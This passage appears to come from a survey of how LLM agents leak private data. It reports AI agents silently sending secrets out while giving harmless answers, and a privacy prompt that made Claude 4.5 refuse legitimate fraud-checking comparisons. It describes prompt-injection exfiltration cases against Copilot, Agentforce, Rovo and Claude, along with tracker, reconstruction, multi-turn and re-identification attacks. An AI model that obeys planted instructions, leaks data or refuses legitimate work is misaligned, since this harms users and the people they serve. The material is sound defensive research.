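Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to install anything. It published an advisory on June 11 and said it had found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. The official description, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), classifies EchoLeak as a command injection, a category that long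 predates language models.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection that caused concrete data exfiltration in a production system. However, only researchers are known to have carried it out, and Willison lists more than a dozen earlier leaks in commercial products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could take only very limited data. On that reading, EchoLeak was new because it had neither limitation.

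Most of the safeguards that failed were ordinary code. The link filter missed some kinds of link, and the list of approved domains included a service that would contact any server. Developers can fix such gaps, as Microsoft did. But the gaps mattered only because Copilot could write any text into an answer, including an address containing a secret. If Copilot could only have returned one of five statuses, it could not have written such an address, even with the same faulty filter.

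Lists of approved domains have failed to protect data in other products too. Willison describes two cases from January 2026, in the email assistant Superhuman and in Anthropic's Claude Cowork. In both, the data went to a domain that the developer had approved but from which the attacker could collect it. Superhuman's developer treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

In June 2026, after that fix, Microsoft disclosed another command injection vulnerability in Copilot that could let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network (*M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, 2026).

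### Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce sells software for keeping records of customers and sales. Its agent platform, Agentforce, can read those records and answer employees' questions about them. Many companies also use a Salesforce feature called Web-to-Lead, which puts a form on their public website and saves each entry as a lead (a possible customer). Anyone on the internet can therefore write text that an agent may later read.

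In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. When an employee asked the agent about a sales lead containing malicious instructions, it put customers' email addresses into an image URL. Salesforce had a list of approved image domains but had let the registration of one expire. The researchers bought that domain and received the data there. Ravia described ForcedLeak as a variant of EchoLeak (The Hacker News, 2025).

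Salesforce corrected the list and added a control called Trusted URLs. According to the security company PromptArmor, the control replaces any untrusted address in an agent's answer with a placeholder. This is a sensible design, because an image can't send data to a server whose address has been removed.

A year later, researchers at Zenity Labs got past the filter with an attack they called SalesBleed. Antipov (2026) describes the steps in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*. An outsider again submitted a hostile lead, which stayed in the database until an employee asked Agentforce to process it. The agent then read other records that the employee had permission to see and wrote details from them into an image address. The filter misclassified certain addresses, including this one, so the employee's browser requested the image. In a second version, the agent's answer appeared in the workplace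 messaging app Slack, which fetched the address to build a link preview.

In their demonstration, the researchers extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports Zenity's warning that the same instruction could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach. Poireault says the exfiltration relied on domain-name lookups, while Antipov describes image requests and Slack previews. Both accounts may be right, since a browser normally looks up a domain before requesting an image from it.

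Agentforce could also show the employee a notice that a security policy had blocked the content, even though the request had already gone out. The employee would reasonably conclude that the data was safe.

Zenity told Salesforce about the flaws on June 1, 2026. Salesforce fixed the filter in August, and by September 21 Zenity had confirmed that the whole attack no longer worked. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, found no sign in public material that criminals had used the attack.

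The hostile text in both Salesforce attacks arrived through a form with fixed fields. A conventional sales database could store the same text without harm, because it would only display or search it. The form became dangerous when Salesforce connected it to an agent that could read the text as an instruction.

### Atlassian Rovo

Atlassian's agent, Rovo, works across the company's products Jira, which tracks tasks as tickets, and Confluence, which stores a company's internal documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that needs no image. The user uploads a file, such as a guide they found online, that contains a hidden instruction, and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as usual. It then adds what it found to the attacker's web address and opens that address with its browsing tool, without asking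 the user for approval.

PromptArmor found that the attack still worked when an administrator had turned off web search for the whole company, because the setting disabled the search but left Rovo with the tool that opens search results. A user who reopened the conversation later saw the suggested changes to their tickets and no trace of the attack. Rovo could also display images from outside servers, which gave attackers a second way to extract data.

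PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on May 23, 2026. Atlassian opened a case and thanked the researchers, but then did not reply for over two months despite several reminders. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings.

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, and there is no evidence that criminals exploited EchoLeak or SalesBleed. That is only partly reassuring, because these attacks can leave little sign that they happened. A victim of the Rovo attack would have seen a normal conversation, and a victim of ShadowLeak might have had no record of the request.

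### Choosing among prepared links

One apparent solution is to stop an agent from writing web addresses and let it open only addresses that already exist. Anthropic built its web-fetch tool for Claude on this principle. The tool could open an address the user had typed, a web search result, or a link on a page it had already fetched. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, quotes documentation in which Anthropic states that Claude may not construct its own addresses and warns that some risk remains.

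In July 2026 Ayush Paul published a way to get data out through those links, which Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*. Paul built a website for a fake coffee shop that gave Claude a pretext for looking up its user's name. The site offered a link for each letter of the alphabet, and each page had further links for the next letter. Claude could see facts about the user from its memory of earlier conversations, and it spelled out the name by following one link after another while the site's log recorded the sequence. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way, although Claude never wrote a web address itself.

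If an attacker offers an agent 26 links, one for each letter, each choice carries at most log₂(26), or about 4.7 bits. A ten-letter city name takes ten choices and at most 47 bits. With ten links, one for each digit, a sixteen-digit card number takes sixteen choices. This is much slower than writing the whole number into one address, but an agent can follow sixteen links in a minute or so.

Claude's choice of link can reveal only about twice as much information as a call to the order API, which can reveal 2.3 bits. But it is far more dangerous, because the API can reveal only an order's status, while the choice of link could depend on anything in Claude's context window. Restricting an agent to a short list of options limits how fast it can leak data without limiting which data it can leak.

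Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it did not pay Paul a reward. It fixed the problem by preventing the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. This blocks the step that made the attack practical, in which Paul's site supplied a new set of links after each choice. dyb argues that an agent that knows private facts can still reveal something through its choice of which pages to request.

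### What a check of the reply misses

Many safety tests judge an agent by its final answer. Lan and colleagues at eBay recorded network traffic instead, to measure how much such tests can miss. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, and automatically fetched a preview of any web address in the conversation. The user always asked it to summarise a page. The researchers put a secret, such as an access key, in the context window, and the page contained an instruction to send the secret to their collection server.

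The instruction appeared in the page's title, description, main text or link text. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects. It had to send the secret either whole or in four pieces, each in a separate request. Thirty trials of each combination gave 480 runs.

The agent contacted the collection server in 423 runs, or 88%. It never did so in 120 further runs with harmless pages, which rules out chance contact. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer was harmless and the secret left only through the network. A tester who checked only the answers, even perfectly, would therefore have caught about 21 of the 423 leaks and estimated the leak rate at roughly 4%.

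Sending the secret in pieces made the attack harder to detect but less reliable. The agent contacted the server in 99% of runs when it had to send the secret whole and in 77% when it had to split it. The share of runs whose first request contained recognisable sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%. A filter that examines each request separately would have trouble catching a four-character fragment, which looks like any other short code.

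The 88% figure is weak evidence about current products because the model was small and old, the secret was in plain view, and the system prompt contained no warning about hostile pages. Lan and colleagues suggest that stronger models might do worse, because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. The much lower attack success rates of newer models are evidence against this. A more lasting result is that a leak can appear in the network traffic without appearing in the answer, since an agent can write a good summary whether or not it has also sent a secret somewhere.

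Warnings in the prompt helped only partly. When the researchers told the model never to follow instructions from web content, the secret still leaked in 67% of runs, and labelling the page as untrusted data made no difference on its own. Allowing requests only to a few approved domains stopped every leak in this test, though the attacker's domain was not on the list.

Lan and colleagues conclude that network traffic is a very reliable sign of an attack because they had no false alarms. But in their experiment, they knew which server belonged to the attacker. A company whose agent contacts hundreds of websites a day doesn't know which are hostile. It would have to judge each request by its contents and origin, and some false alarms seem unavoidable. The company could still run a similar test before deployment, using a fake secret and a server it controls. If someone else hosts the agent, the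 company would also need the host's records, because its own may not show the traffic.

### Leaks without an attacker

Agents also disclose private data when nobody is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports a joint test from June 2026 by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes gave three large models 12 routine tasks, such as writing welcome emails to new employees, booking a flight and processing a refund. The files and databases for each task mixed necessary information with passwords, health details or internal notes.

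Each institute built its own version of the tasks and ran each one ten times per model, for 720 runs in total. Another model played the user and graded the results against yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safe handling of data. It read the full record of each run, including tool calls, so it could catch an agent that put a password in an email and then gave its user a summary that showed no sign of the leak.

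Between 15% and 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. The institutes' combined total was 189 of the 703 runs that finished within the limits, or 27%. Of the runs that could be graded, 42% had at least one safety failure.

In one task, which closely resembled the order agent's job, a customer asked about a delayed laptop and pressed for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to share. In Singapore's runs of this task, two of the three models met every correctness criterion but never met every safety criterion. A shop that checked only for correct answers would have missed these safety failures. The third model met every safety criterion in all 60 of its runs across Singapore's six tasks, so this kind of failure is not inevitable.

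In these figures, a run counted as unsafe if it broke even one criterion. The criteria covered retrieving more data than necessary as well as showing it to the wrong person, so an unsafe run did not necessarily expose data to the wrong person. The models met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety criteria. The results also depended on who built the test. On Singapore's six tasks, the safest model was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs in Singapore's version and 35% in Korea's.

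An agent may leave a password out of nine emails and include it in the tenth, so a single test can miss the leak. This is harder to catch than an ordinary API that returns an extra field, which usually does so every time and can be found with one request.

For a company that uses a model with strong resistance to injection, everyday mistakes may expose data more often than attacks do. The tests of mistakes and attacks used different models and counted different things, so their percentages can't be compared directly. An attacker will also look for the most valuable record, while a mistake exposes whatever the agent was working with, which can still be serious. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) reports that coding agents had put internal images from more than 300 organisations in public code repositories while helping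 with code reviews. No attacker had to trick the agents, and anyone who found the repositories could view the images.

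## How permitted answers can be combined to reveal protected data

In an inference attack, the attacker asks several questions that the policy allows and works out a protected fact from the answers, none of which contains it. A perfect filter on every output channel would stop exfiltration, in which at least one message contains protected data, but it would not stop inference.

Database researchers already treated inference from permitted answers as a separate problem in the 1970s. *Data Security*, by Denning and Denning, distinguishes three kinds of controls. Access controls regulate who may read or write which data, flow controls regulate where values may travel, and inference controls stop people from deducing confidential facts through carefully designed sequences of statistical queries. A company can implement access and flow controls correctly without having any inference controls.

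### Subtracting totals and halving ranges

The simplest inference attack is subtraction, or differencing. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a tax database that analysts query through an agent. The policy allows totals but protects each person's tax. An analyst asks for the total over all regions, then for the total over all regions except North, where only one taxpayer lives. If the answers are 48,310,000 and 48,192,000, the taxpayer in North paid the difference, 118,000. Each answer is a total over many people, so checking each query separately would not reveal the attack.

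Yes-or-no answers can also reveal a protected value. For example, a personnel agent may be forbidden to disclose a salary but allowed to say whether an employee earns enough to qualify for a benefit. A whole-number salary below 131,072 has 2¹⁷ possible values, and each question can halve that number if the attacker chooses the right threshold. For a salary of 52,400, the attacker asks whether it is at least 65,536 (no), 32,768 (yes), 49,152 (yes), 57,344 (no) and 53,248 (no). These five answers narrow the salary to between 49,152 and 53,247, and another twelve determine it exactly. Many attackers could stop after seven questions, when only 1,024 values remain. Restricting the agent to one-bit answers, like restricting it to a choice among prepared links, only slows the attacker down.

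Refusing all questions about individuals doesn't prevent this either. If a department has only one female professor, a count of the female professors there who earn at least 65,536 reveals whether she earns that much. Denning and Schlörer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that "seemingly innocuous statistics contain small vestiges of the data", and that someone who correlates enough of them can recover a person's record.

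### The tracker attack

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that refusing questions about very small groups almost never works as a defence. Its example is a database of 12 university employees that answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10 people. Without the upper limit, an attacker could work out one person's data by subtracting the total for everyone else from the total for all 12.

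The attacker knows that an employee called Dodd is the only female professor of computer science and wants her salary. A direct question concerns one person, so the database refuses it. The attacker instead asks for two totals:

1. The five women earn $90,000 between them.
2. The four women who are not computer science professors earn $75,000.

Both groups are large enough, and the difference is Dodd's salary of $15,000. The second group is called a tracker because it helps the attacker track down someone the rule was meant to hide.

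That tracker works only for Dodd. Denning and her co-authors also found a general tracker, a single group that gives access to everyone. If the database has n records and refuses groups smaller than k or larger than n − k, any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members will do. For a forbidden small group C, the total is

total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(everyone)

The first two terms on the right count the members of C twice and every other employee once, so subtracting the figure for all employees leaves the figure for C. In the example, T can be the seven men. The men and Dodd together earn $119,000, and the women, including Dodd, earn $90,000. The attacker adds the men's total to the women's to get $194,000 for everyone. Subtracting that from the sum of the first two figures again gives $15,000. The same T works for any other employee.

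A general tracker always exists if the database has at least 4k records and its categories divide people into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. Real databases easily meet that condition. In one medical database, ten characteristics were enough to single out 98% of the patients. Raising the minimum group size doesn't solve the problem, because other kinds of tracker work when k is a third of the database's size, and individual trackers usually exist even when k is close to half. With k that high, the database refuses so many questions that it is hardly any use for statistics. Denning and colleagues concluded that no system can keep individual records completely secret while giving exact statistics about any group a user defines.

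### Reconstruction from inexact answers

If exact answers are the problem, the database could add random errors to them. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim established how large those errors have to be. Their result, which Choromanski and Malkin restate and extend, applies under these conditions:

- Each of n people has one secret bit, such as whether they have a certain disease.
- The attacker can choose any subset of people and ask how many of them have the disease.
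- The answers may be wrong in any way, but the errors are well below √n.
- The attacker can ask many questions, at least in the order of n.

An attacker can then reconstruct nearly the whole database with a fairly simple algorithm that asks about random subsets. For 10,000 patients, √n is 100, so answers that are off by only a few people offer no lasting protection. The theorem describes what happens as databases grow and doesn't give an exact safe level of error for any particular database.

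The attack works by elimination. If a guess at the whole database is wrong about a large share of the patients, its count for a typical random subset differs from the true count by something like √n. Errors in the answers that are much smaller than this can't hide the difference, so with enough questions the attacker can rule out every guess except those that are nearly right. Errors of about √n or slightly more can protect the records against attackers with realistic computing power.

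The condition about subsets matters most for agents. If an agent writes its own database queries, a user can choose a random subset by pasting in a list of patient numbers or asking about everyone whose number ends in 3, 5 or 8. A fixed report that gives one count for each of ten departments doesn't allow this.

### Reconstruction attacks on data agents

Wang and colleagues tested whether such attacks work on data agents, which answer questions by querying databases and running code. They devised 14 attack techniques and wrote 25 attacks for each, using five templates on five databases. They ran the 350 attacks on four open-source agents and two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent, although only 275 could be run on BigQuery. They then repeated all 350 on one open-source agent, DB-GPT, using three other models, for a total of 3,075 tests.

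Two of the techniques were reconstruction attacks. In one, the attacker sent a series of permitted queries and combined the answers. In the other, the attacker described a goal in a single request, and the agent planned the queries and combined the answers.

| System | Attacker issues the queries | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-source agents | 8–44% | 20–40% |
| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
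| Databricks | 0% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |

The commercial services did better than most of the open-source agents. Databricks often refused hijacking attempts, citing the policy it had to follow, and Wang and colleagues recommend keeping such instructions in the agent's context throughout a session. Their attacks with planted evidence were much more successful, and two of these techniques worked at least 80% of the time on both services.

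Each percentage for a single system is based on 25 attacks, so 4% is one success and 12% is three. Databricks' 0% doesn't rule out a weakness, since a system that fails against 10% of attacks would still have about a 7% chance of passing all 25 tests. The low end of the open-source range doesn't necessarily indicate good protection either. One agent, DataInterpreter, often failed to connect to the database, which protected it from attacks in general.

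The figures also cover more than pure inference, because a test counted as a success if it produced any unauthorised effect, even if the attacker did not recover a complete record. Both techniques exploited database accounts with broader rights than the user should have had, so tighter permissions might have stopped some of the attacks without tracking combined answers.

Changing the model made the biggest difference when the agent had to plan the attack from a single request. The success rate of these attacks fell from 40% to between 4% and 8%, while step-by-step attacks still worked 16% to 32% of the time. A likely reason is that a single request has to state its goal, which a more careful model can recognise and refuse, while an attacker who asks one harmless question at a time never has to mention it. Newer models have since replaced all four tested models and may well refuse more of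 the single requests, but they would have the same difficulty with a goal that is never stated.

### Long conversations

An attacker can also question an agent over many turns instead of using arithmetic. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) tested this by giving an agent a person's records, a task, and a list of which facts it could share. In one scenario, a hospital's agent answered an insurer's questions about a claim. In the other, an agent arranged a job interview using the candidate's calendar. A second model played the questioner and had up to 100 turns to extract one protected fact. A third model, which was given that fact, checked after every turn whether it had leaked. Each test covered 20 people.

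Most of the tests measured explicit disclosures, in which the agent broke its rule. In one conversation, the agent first reported no family history of heart disease. The questioner then mentioned new guidelines on genetic testing and asked about hereditary markers, and the agent disclosed an early fatal heart attack on the mother's side. The best questioner obtained the family history in 75% of conversations. An older attack, which repeated single questions with no memory of the answers, succeeded in 15% with the same number of attempts.

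For a questioner that planned several steps ahead, the chance of a leak on each turn peaked after about 10 to 20 turns and then declined. That peak comes from one scenario, in which the questioner was trying to find out about confidential meetings. For a questioner that only reacted to the last answer, the chance was highest at the start. Honest users finished their tasks in two to five turns, so a limit on conversation length would barely affect them. The limit would be less effective against the reactive questioner, and it would not help if an attacker could open a new conversation.

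Stronger questioners succeeded more often. With the agent's model unchanged, the success rate was 55% for a questioner with 8 billion parameters, 65% for one with 32 billion and 90% for one with 70 billion. The middle model came from a different family, so size may not explain the whole difference. The result still suggests that a company should test its agent with a questioner at least as strong as the models attackers can use. All of these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current agent would leak data.

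The researchers also tested a questioner that could guess the patient's mental health condition, which the agent was not allowed to disclose. In one case, the agent mentioned a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and the questioner correctly inferred depression. To measure its confidence, the researchers had it guess repeatedly from altered versions of the conversation, and accepted a guess only if the questioner gave it at least 90% of the time. By this standard, the questioner that planned ahead identified the condition of 70% of patients, including cases where the agent disclosed it explicitly.

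Das and colleagues then tracked how the questioner's probability for the correct condition changed from its estimate before the conversation. In successful attacks, it often rose by as much as 0.9. When the questioner never settled on the correct condition, the probability usually fell, but on some turns it still rose by up to 0.9. Counting only correct final guesses therefore misses some of what an attacker learns.

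Wrong guesses can also do harm. For every patient who had no mental health condition, the questioner guessed one, typically because the conversation had turned to depression or anxiety in general. An insurer who acted on such a guess could treat a healthy person as ill. A check for disclosed data would not catch this, because there was no diagnosis to disclose.

### Facts from separate sessions

Sometimes an agent connects facts itself, without an attacker. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, describe a user who tells an agent the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A third session contains a public directory entry showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Each fact is harmless alone, but when the user later asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent might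 mention the counselling in its reply.

The researchers built 288 invented cases like this one and tested six systems that give agents long-term memory. The agents had a short instruction not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. A case counted as a leak if at least two of three answers stated the whole connection. Leaks occurred in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when the model could read the full history. None occurred when the model had no history. The model was small (9 billion parameters) and the cases were built to be risky, so these rates are not estimates of how often such leaks happen to real users.

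In these cases, nobody could have flagged the date or the code when the agent saved it, because the fact that made it sensitive arrived later. Yang and colleagues also found that removing the links between records could change whether an agent stated the connection, even when every value remained visible. A scan for sensitive words in stored notes would miss this risk, which comes from combining the notes.

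### Keeping track of past answers

Access controls have the same weakness. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) notes that even sophisticated ones keep no history of the information they have already given out. Query auditing adds that history. Before answering, an auditor checks whether the new answer, combined with the earlier ones, would reveal a protected value. For totals, it does this by solving equations. In the tax database, the auditor would refuse to give the second total because subtracting it from the first would reveal one person's value.

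A refusal can itself reveal protected data. Suppose an attacker knows that the highest of three salaries is 90,000 and asks for the highest of the first two. If the answer is also 90,000, it is safe to give, because either of those two people could earn that amount. If it is lower, it would reveal that the third person earns 90,000, so the auditor refuses. But an attacker who knows this rule can infer the third person's salary from the refusal. A safer auditor decides without looking at the true answer and refuses whenever any possible answer could cause a leak. It therefore refuses more questions, including many from honest users.

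An auditor also has to identify who is asking. Two analysts can each ask for one of the tax totals and combine the answers, which an auditor that checks each user's history separately would miss. Checking everyone's history together avoids this, but early users can then exhaust the queries available to later users.

*PlanTwin* (2026), a design for agents that use a cloud model, has a simpler form of tracking. It gives each field in a record a weight based on how much the field could help identify someone. A local gatekeeper adds up the weights of the fields it has released about each object and blocks any release that would take the total over a limit. This takes little computation and is easy to check, but it is not a formal guarantee. Adding weights can't account for combinations such as the date and the booking code, which reveal far more together than separately.

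Another approach is to train the model to recognise dangerous sequences of questions. *SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that turn plain-language questions into SQL. One of its policies forbids showing students' names together with their learning disabilities. An attacker could ask for everyone in a class, then for the students without a disability, and subtract the second list from the first. The researchers identified nine such patterns, generated harmful and harmless conversations from them, and trained small models on these to assess the risk before writing any SQL.

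On the researchers' own test of 540 conversations, training raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 52.4% to 84.6%, but the test came from the same process as the training data. On an older, independent test of single questions, the trained model scored 64.4%, only slightly ahead of the 61.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model with no such training. Conventional rule-based checks scored 35% to 41% on that test, worse than random guessing. Because the trained model misjudged about a third of the single questions, it is not a dependable auditor by itself, though it may be a useful addition to one.

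### Differential privacy

Differential privacy avoids having to recognise attacks. It limits how much all the answers together can depend on any one person, whatever the attacker asks or already knows. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing someone's record makes any outcome at most about 11% more likely.

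The usual method adds random noise in proportion to the largest difference one person could make. One person changes a count by at most 1, so at ε = 0.1 the noise is typically around 10. If the tax office caps each person's contribution to a total at 200,000, the noise is typically around 2 million. This is about 4% of the national total, which many analysts could accept. But both totals in the subtraction attack would be off by about that much, so subtracting one from the other would reveal almost nothing about a tax bill of 118,000.

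If an attacker asks several questions whose answers are differentially private with parameters ε₁, ε₂ and so on, the answers together are differentially private with the sum of those parameters. Ten answers at 0.1 add up to 1.0, which lets one person's record change the probability of a given set of answers by a factor of up to about 2.7. A hundred add up to 10, which raises that factor to about 22,000 and leaves almost no guarantee. The database's operator therefore sets a total budget in advance, and the database has to stop answering new questions once it is used up. More refined accounting makes the total grow more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of questions, but leaves a small chance that the limit fails.

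*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) gives an idea of how much accuracy agents lose when noise is added. It measured errors in risk classification under several methods of adding noise, with a total privacy budget that averaged about six times ε. The error was below 1% at ε = 5, but between 3.6% and 15.7% at ε = 0.1. It depended considerably on the method, so a careful design can recover some of the lost accuracy.

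Free text is harder to protect with noise than a number is. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, treat the model's random choice of tokens as the source of noise. They derive limits on leakage that depend on the message's length and on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choices are. Each token releases more information, so leakage also adds up within a single reply. More randomness gives better protection but makes the text worse.

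Differential privacy also suits only some of an agent's work, because noise can protect statistics about many people but makes answers about individuals unreliable. At ε = 0.1, a yes-or-no answer about one employee's benefits could be correct only about 52.5% of the time, which is barely better than chance. The order agent has to tell customers the exact status of their own parcels. Agents that answer questions about individuals therefore need some other safeguard. Of the mechanisms that Lahjouji and Colaco survey, only information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where it may go, addresses both combined queries and inference across sessions.

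### Why free text is harder to audit

An auditor of numerical queries can write each total that the tax database returns as an equation. An agent, however, might tell an analyst that North's figure is "well above the average for a single household". This sentence reveals a range, a comparison and the fact that North has only one household, and the auditor has no standard way to turn it into equations.

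The company can log the SQL that the agent writes. If the agent only passes on the results of its queries, an auditor can check the logged queries and ignore the user's wording. But agents often read more rows than they report, and the reply can depend on any row they read. An auditor that assumed every row had been disclosed would soon refuse nearly every query.

Readers can also use general knowledge to infer protected data. The link between sertraline and depression comes from medicine, so no equation over the hospital's records captures it. To catch the inference, an auditor would have to anticipate what a well-informed reader could conclude from any combination of permitted facts. A language model can attempt this, as the SafeNlidb models do, but it sometimes makes mistakes and can't prove that its judgement is correct.

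### How much of the problem is new

Trackers are more than 40 years older than LLM agents, and the mathematics behind them has little to do with agents. Subtraction works the same way whether the attacker types a formula or a sentence. The databases of 1979 were vulnerable because their query languages were already open-ended enough to let users define any group they liked.

An agent can be safer than a plain SQL account with the same rights. With the SQL account, the database would run every permitted query, so the analyst's subtraction would succeed every time. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested stopped more than half of the reconstruction attacks.

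A company that publishes ten fixed totals can check once, before release, whether any combination of them isolates a person. If an agent replaces those reports, users can ask an unlimited number of questions, which someone has to check as they arrive. Liu and colleagues note that the agent also opens the database to people who can't write SQL. Some of them will be able to request a reconstruction in one sentence without knowing what a tracker is. The agent can also draw on medical knowledge, old emails and earlier sessions, which the 1979 attacks could not use.

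## How identities and hidden records are inferred from weak clues and behaviour

An attacker can infer a hidden value from an agent's answers alone by subtracting one permitted total from another. Other inferences rely on outside knowledge, such as a web page that matches an anonymous record, or on watching what the agent does.

Re-identification links an anonymous record to a named person, for instance by working out which scientist gave an unsigned interview. Attribute inference deduces a fact about someone that they didn't state, such as their home city from a remark about a tram line. Membership inference deduces whether a particular record is in a collection. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) gives the example of a medical question-answering tool for a single disease. Anyone who learns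 that the tool contains a patient's clinical notes also learns the patient's diagnosis.

### Rebuilding an identity from weak clues

Removing names has never been enough to make records anonymous. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender could together single out 87% of the US population. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later matched Netflix's anonymised film ratings to public IMDb profiles. Such work took specialist skill and a custom algorithm, so in practice most people were safe from it.

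Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether agents remove that protection. They gave an agent the rating histories of 1,000 anonymous Netflix users, plus a few ratings by one of them, and asked which user it was. To imitate imperfect knowledge, they changed about half of those ratings by one star and moved the dates by up to three weeks. GPT-5 found the right user 99% of the time from eight ratings and 79% of the time from two. With two ratings, Narayanan and Shmatikov's algorithm was right 56% to 60% of the time, depending on how much error in the dates it allowed, and Claude 4.5 did slightly worse, at 53%. Both agents needed only a plain-language instruction to compare films, ratings and dates, rather than a custom algorithm.

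The other classical case used search histories that AOL released in 2006 with numbers in place of users' names. Ko and colleagues picked 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, and gave them to an agent with web search. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence, linking them to their old searches about illness, debt or a lawsuit. In one case, only one person fitted the combination of searches about a specialised profession, local institutions and certain venues, though each clue alone fitted many people. Because the researchers chose histories rich in clues, ten out of 40 is weak evidence of how easily the average user could be identified.

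The same method worked on records of people talking to AI. The agent identified six scientists from redacted interviews that Anthropic had published about their use of AI. It also identified one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations.

### Identification as a by-product

Ko and colleagues also built a benchmark, InferLink, to test whether agents identify people when nobody asks them to. Each case has two tables of ten records, one anonymous and one not, and exactly one person appears in both. In one case, the tables hold a shop's purchases and its anonymous product reviews. The user either asks a harmless question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, or names a customer and asks the agent to find their anonymous record. The researchers ran both versions with and without a system prompt telling the agent to protect privacy.

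| Request | Model | Person identified, without → with privacy prompt | Task score (out of 100), without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | o4-mini | 40% → 5% | 82 → 75 |
| Harmless analysis | GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 87 → 77 |
| Harmless analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 97 → 92 |
| Find a named customer | o4-mini | 72% → 20% | 77 → 60 |
| Find a named customer | GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 87 → 82 |
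| Find a named customer | Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 99 → 45 |

Matching ten records against ten is easy, so the test measures an agent's willingness to identify people more than its ability. Claude 4.5 identified people in about three-quarters of the harmless tasks. The privacy prompt nearly stopped this but lowered the score for useful work by between five and ten points.

When the user named a target, the same prompt cut Claude 4.5's task score by more than half, because the model also refused legitimate comparisons between the tables. People could disagree about how much of that loss is a drawback, since the user had asked the model to identify someone. But the shop in the example suspected the customer of posting fake reviews, and it is reasonable for a shop to check for fraud.

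### Newer agents and stronger safeguards

All three of those models are now old. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), published in October, tested newer ones on 822 synthetic interviews. Wen and Li based each interview on public information about a real person who had hosted a question-and-answer session on Reddit, then removed direct identifiers. They told the agents to name the speaker and blocked search results from the Reddit forum.

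The five best set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training, so turning off search reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. When the six strongest set-ups reported high confidence, they were correct 89% to 97% of the time. An attacker with thousands of transcripts could therefore discard the low-confidence matches and expect most of the rest to be correct.

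People who host public question sessions are easier to find than most, and the people Lermen and colleagues studied may have been too. Their agent identified 67% of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, and 90% of the names it gave were correct, but all of these users had linked their accounts to LinkedIn before the researchers removed the links. The cost of one to four dollars per attempt is probably more representative.

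Wen and Li tested several safeguards on 143 interviews that at least one agent had solved. Masking names, places and similar terms lowered the agents' average accuracy only from 75% to 62%, because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job described alongside a project and its dates. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34%, but it also made the interviews inaccurate, and some agents noticed the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) proposes a more selective method that masks risky details, then rewrites the text around them. The method kept 72% to 76% of the text's measured usefulness.

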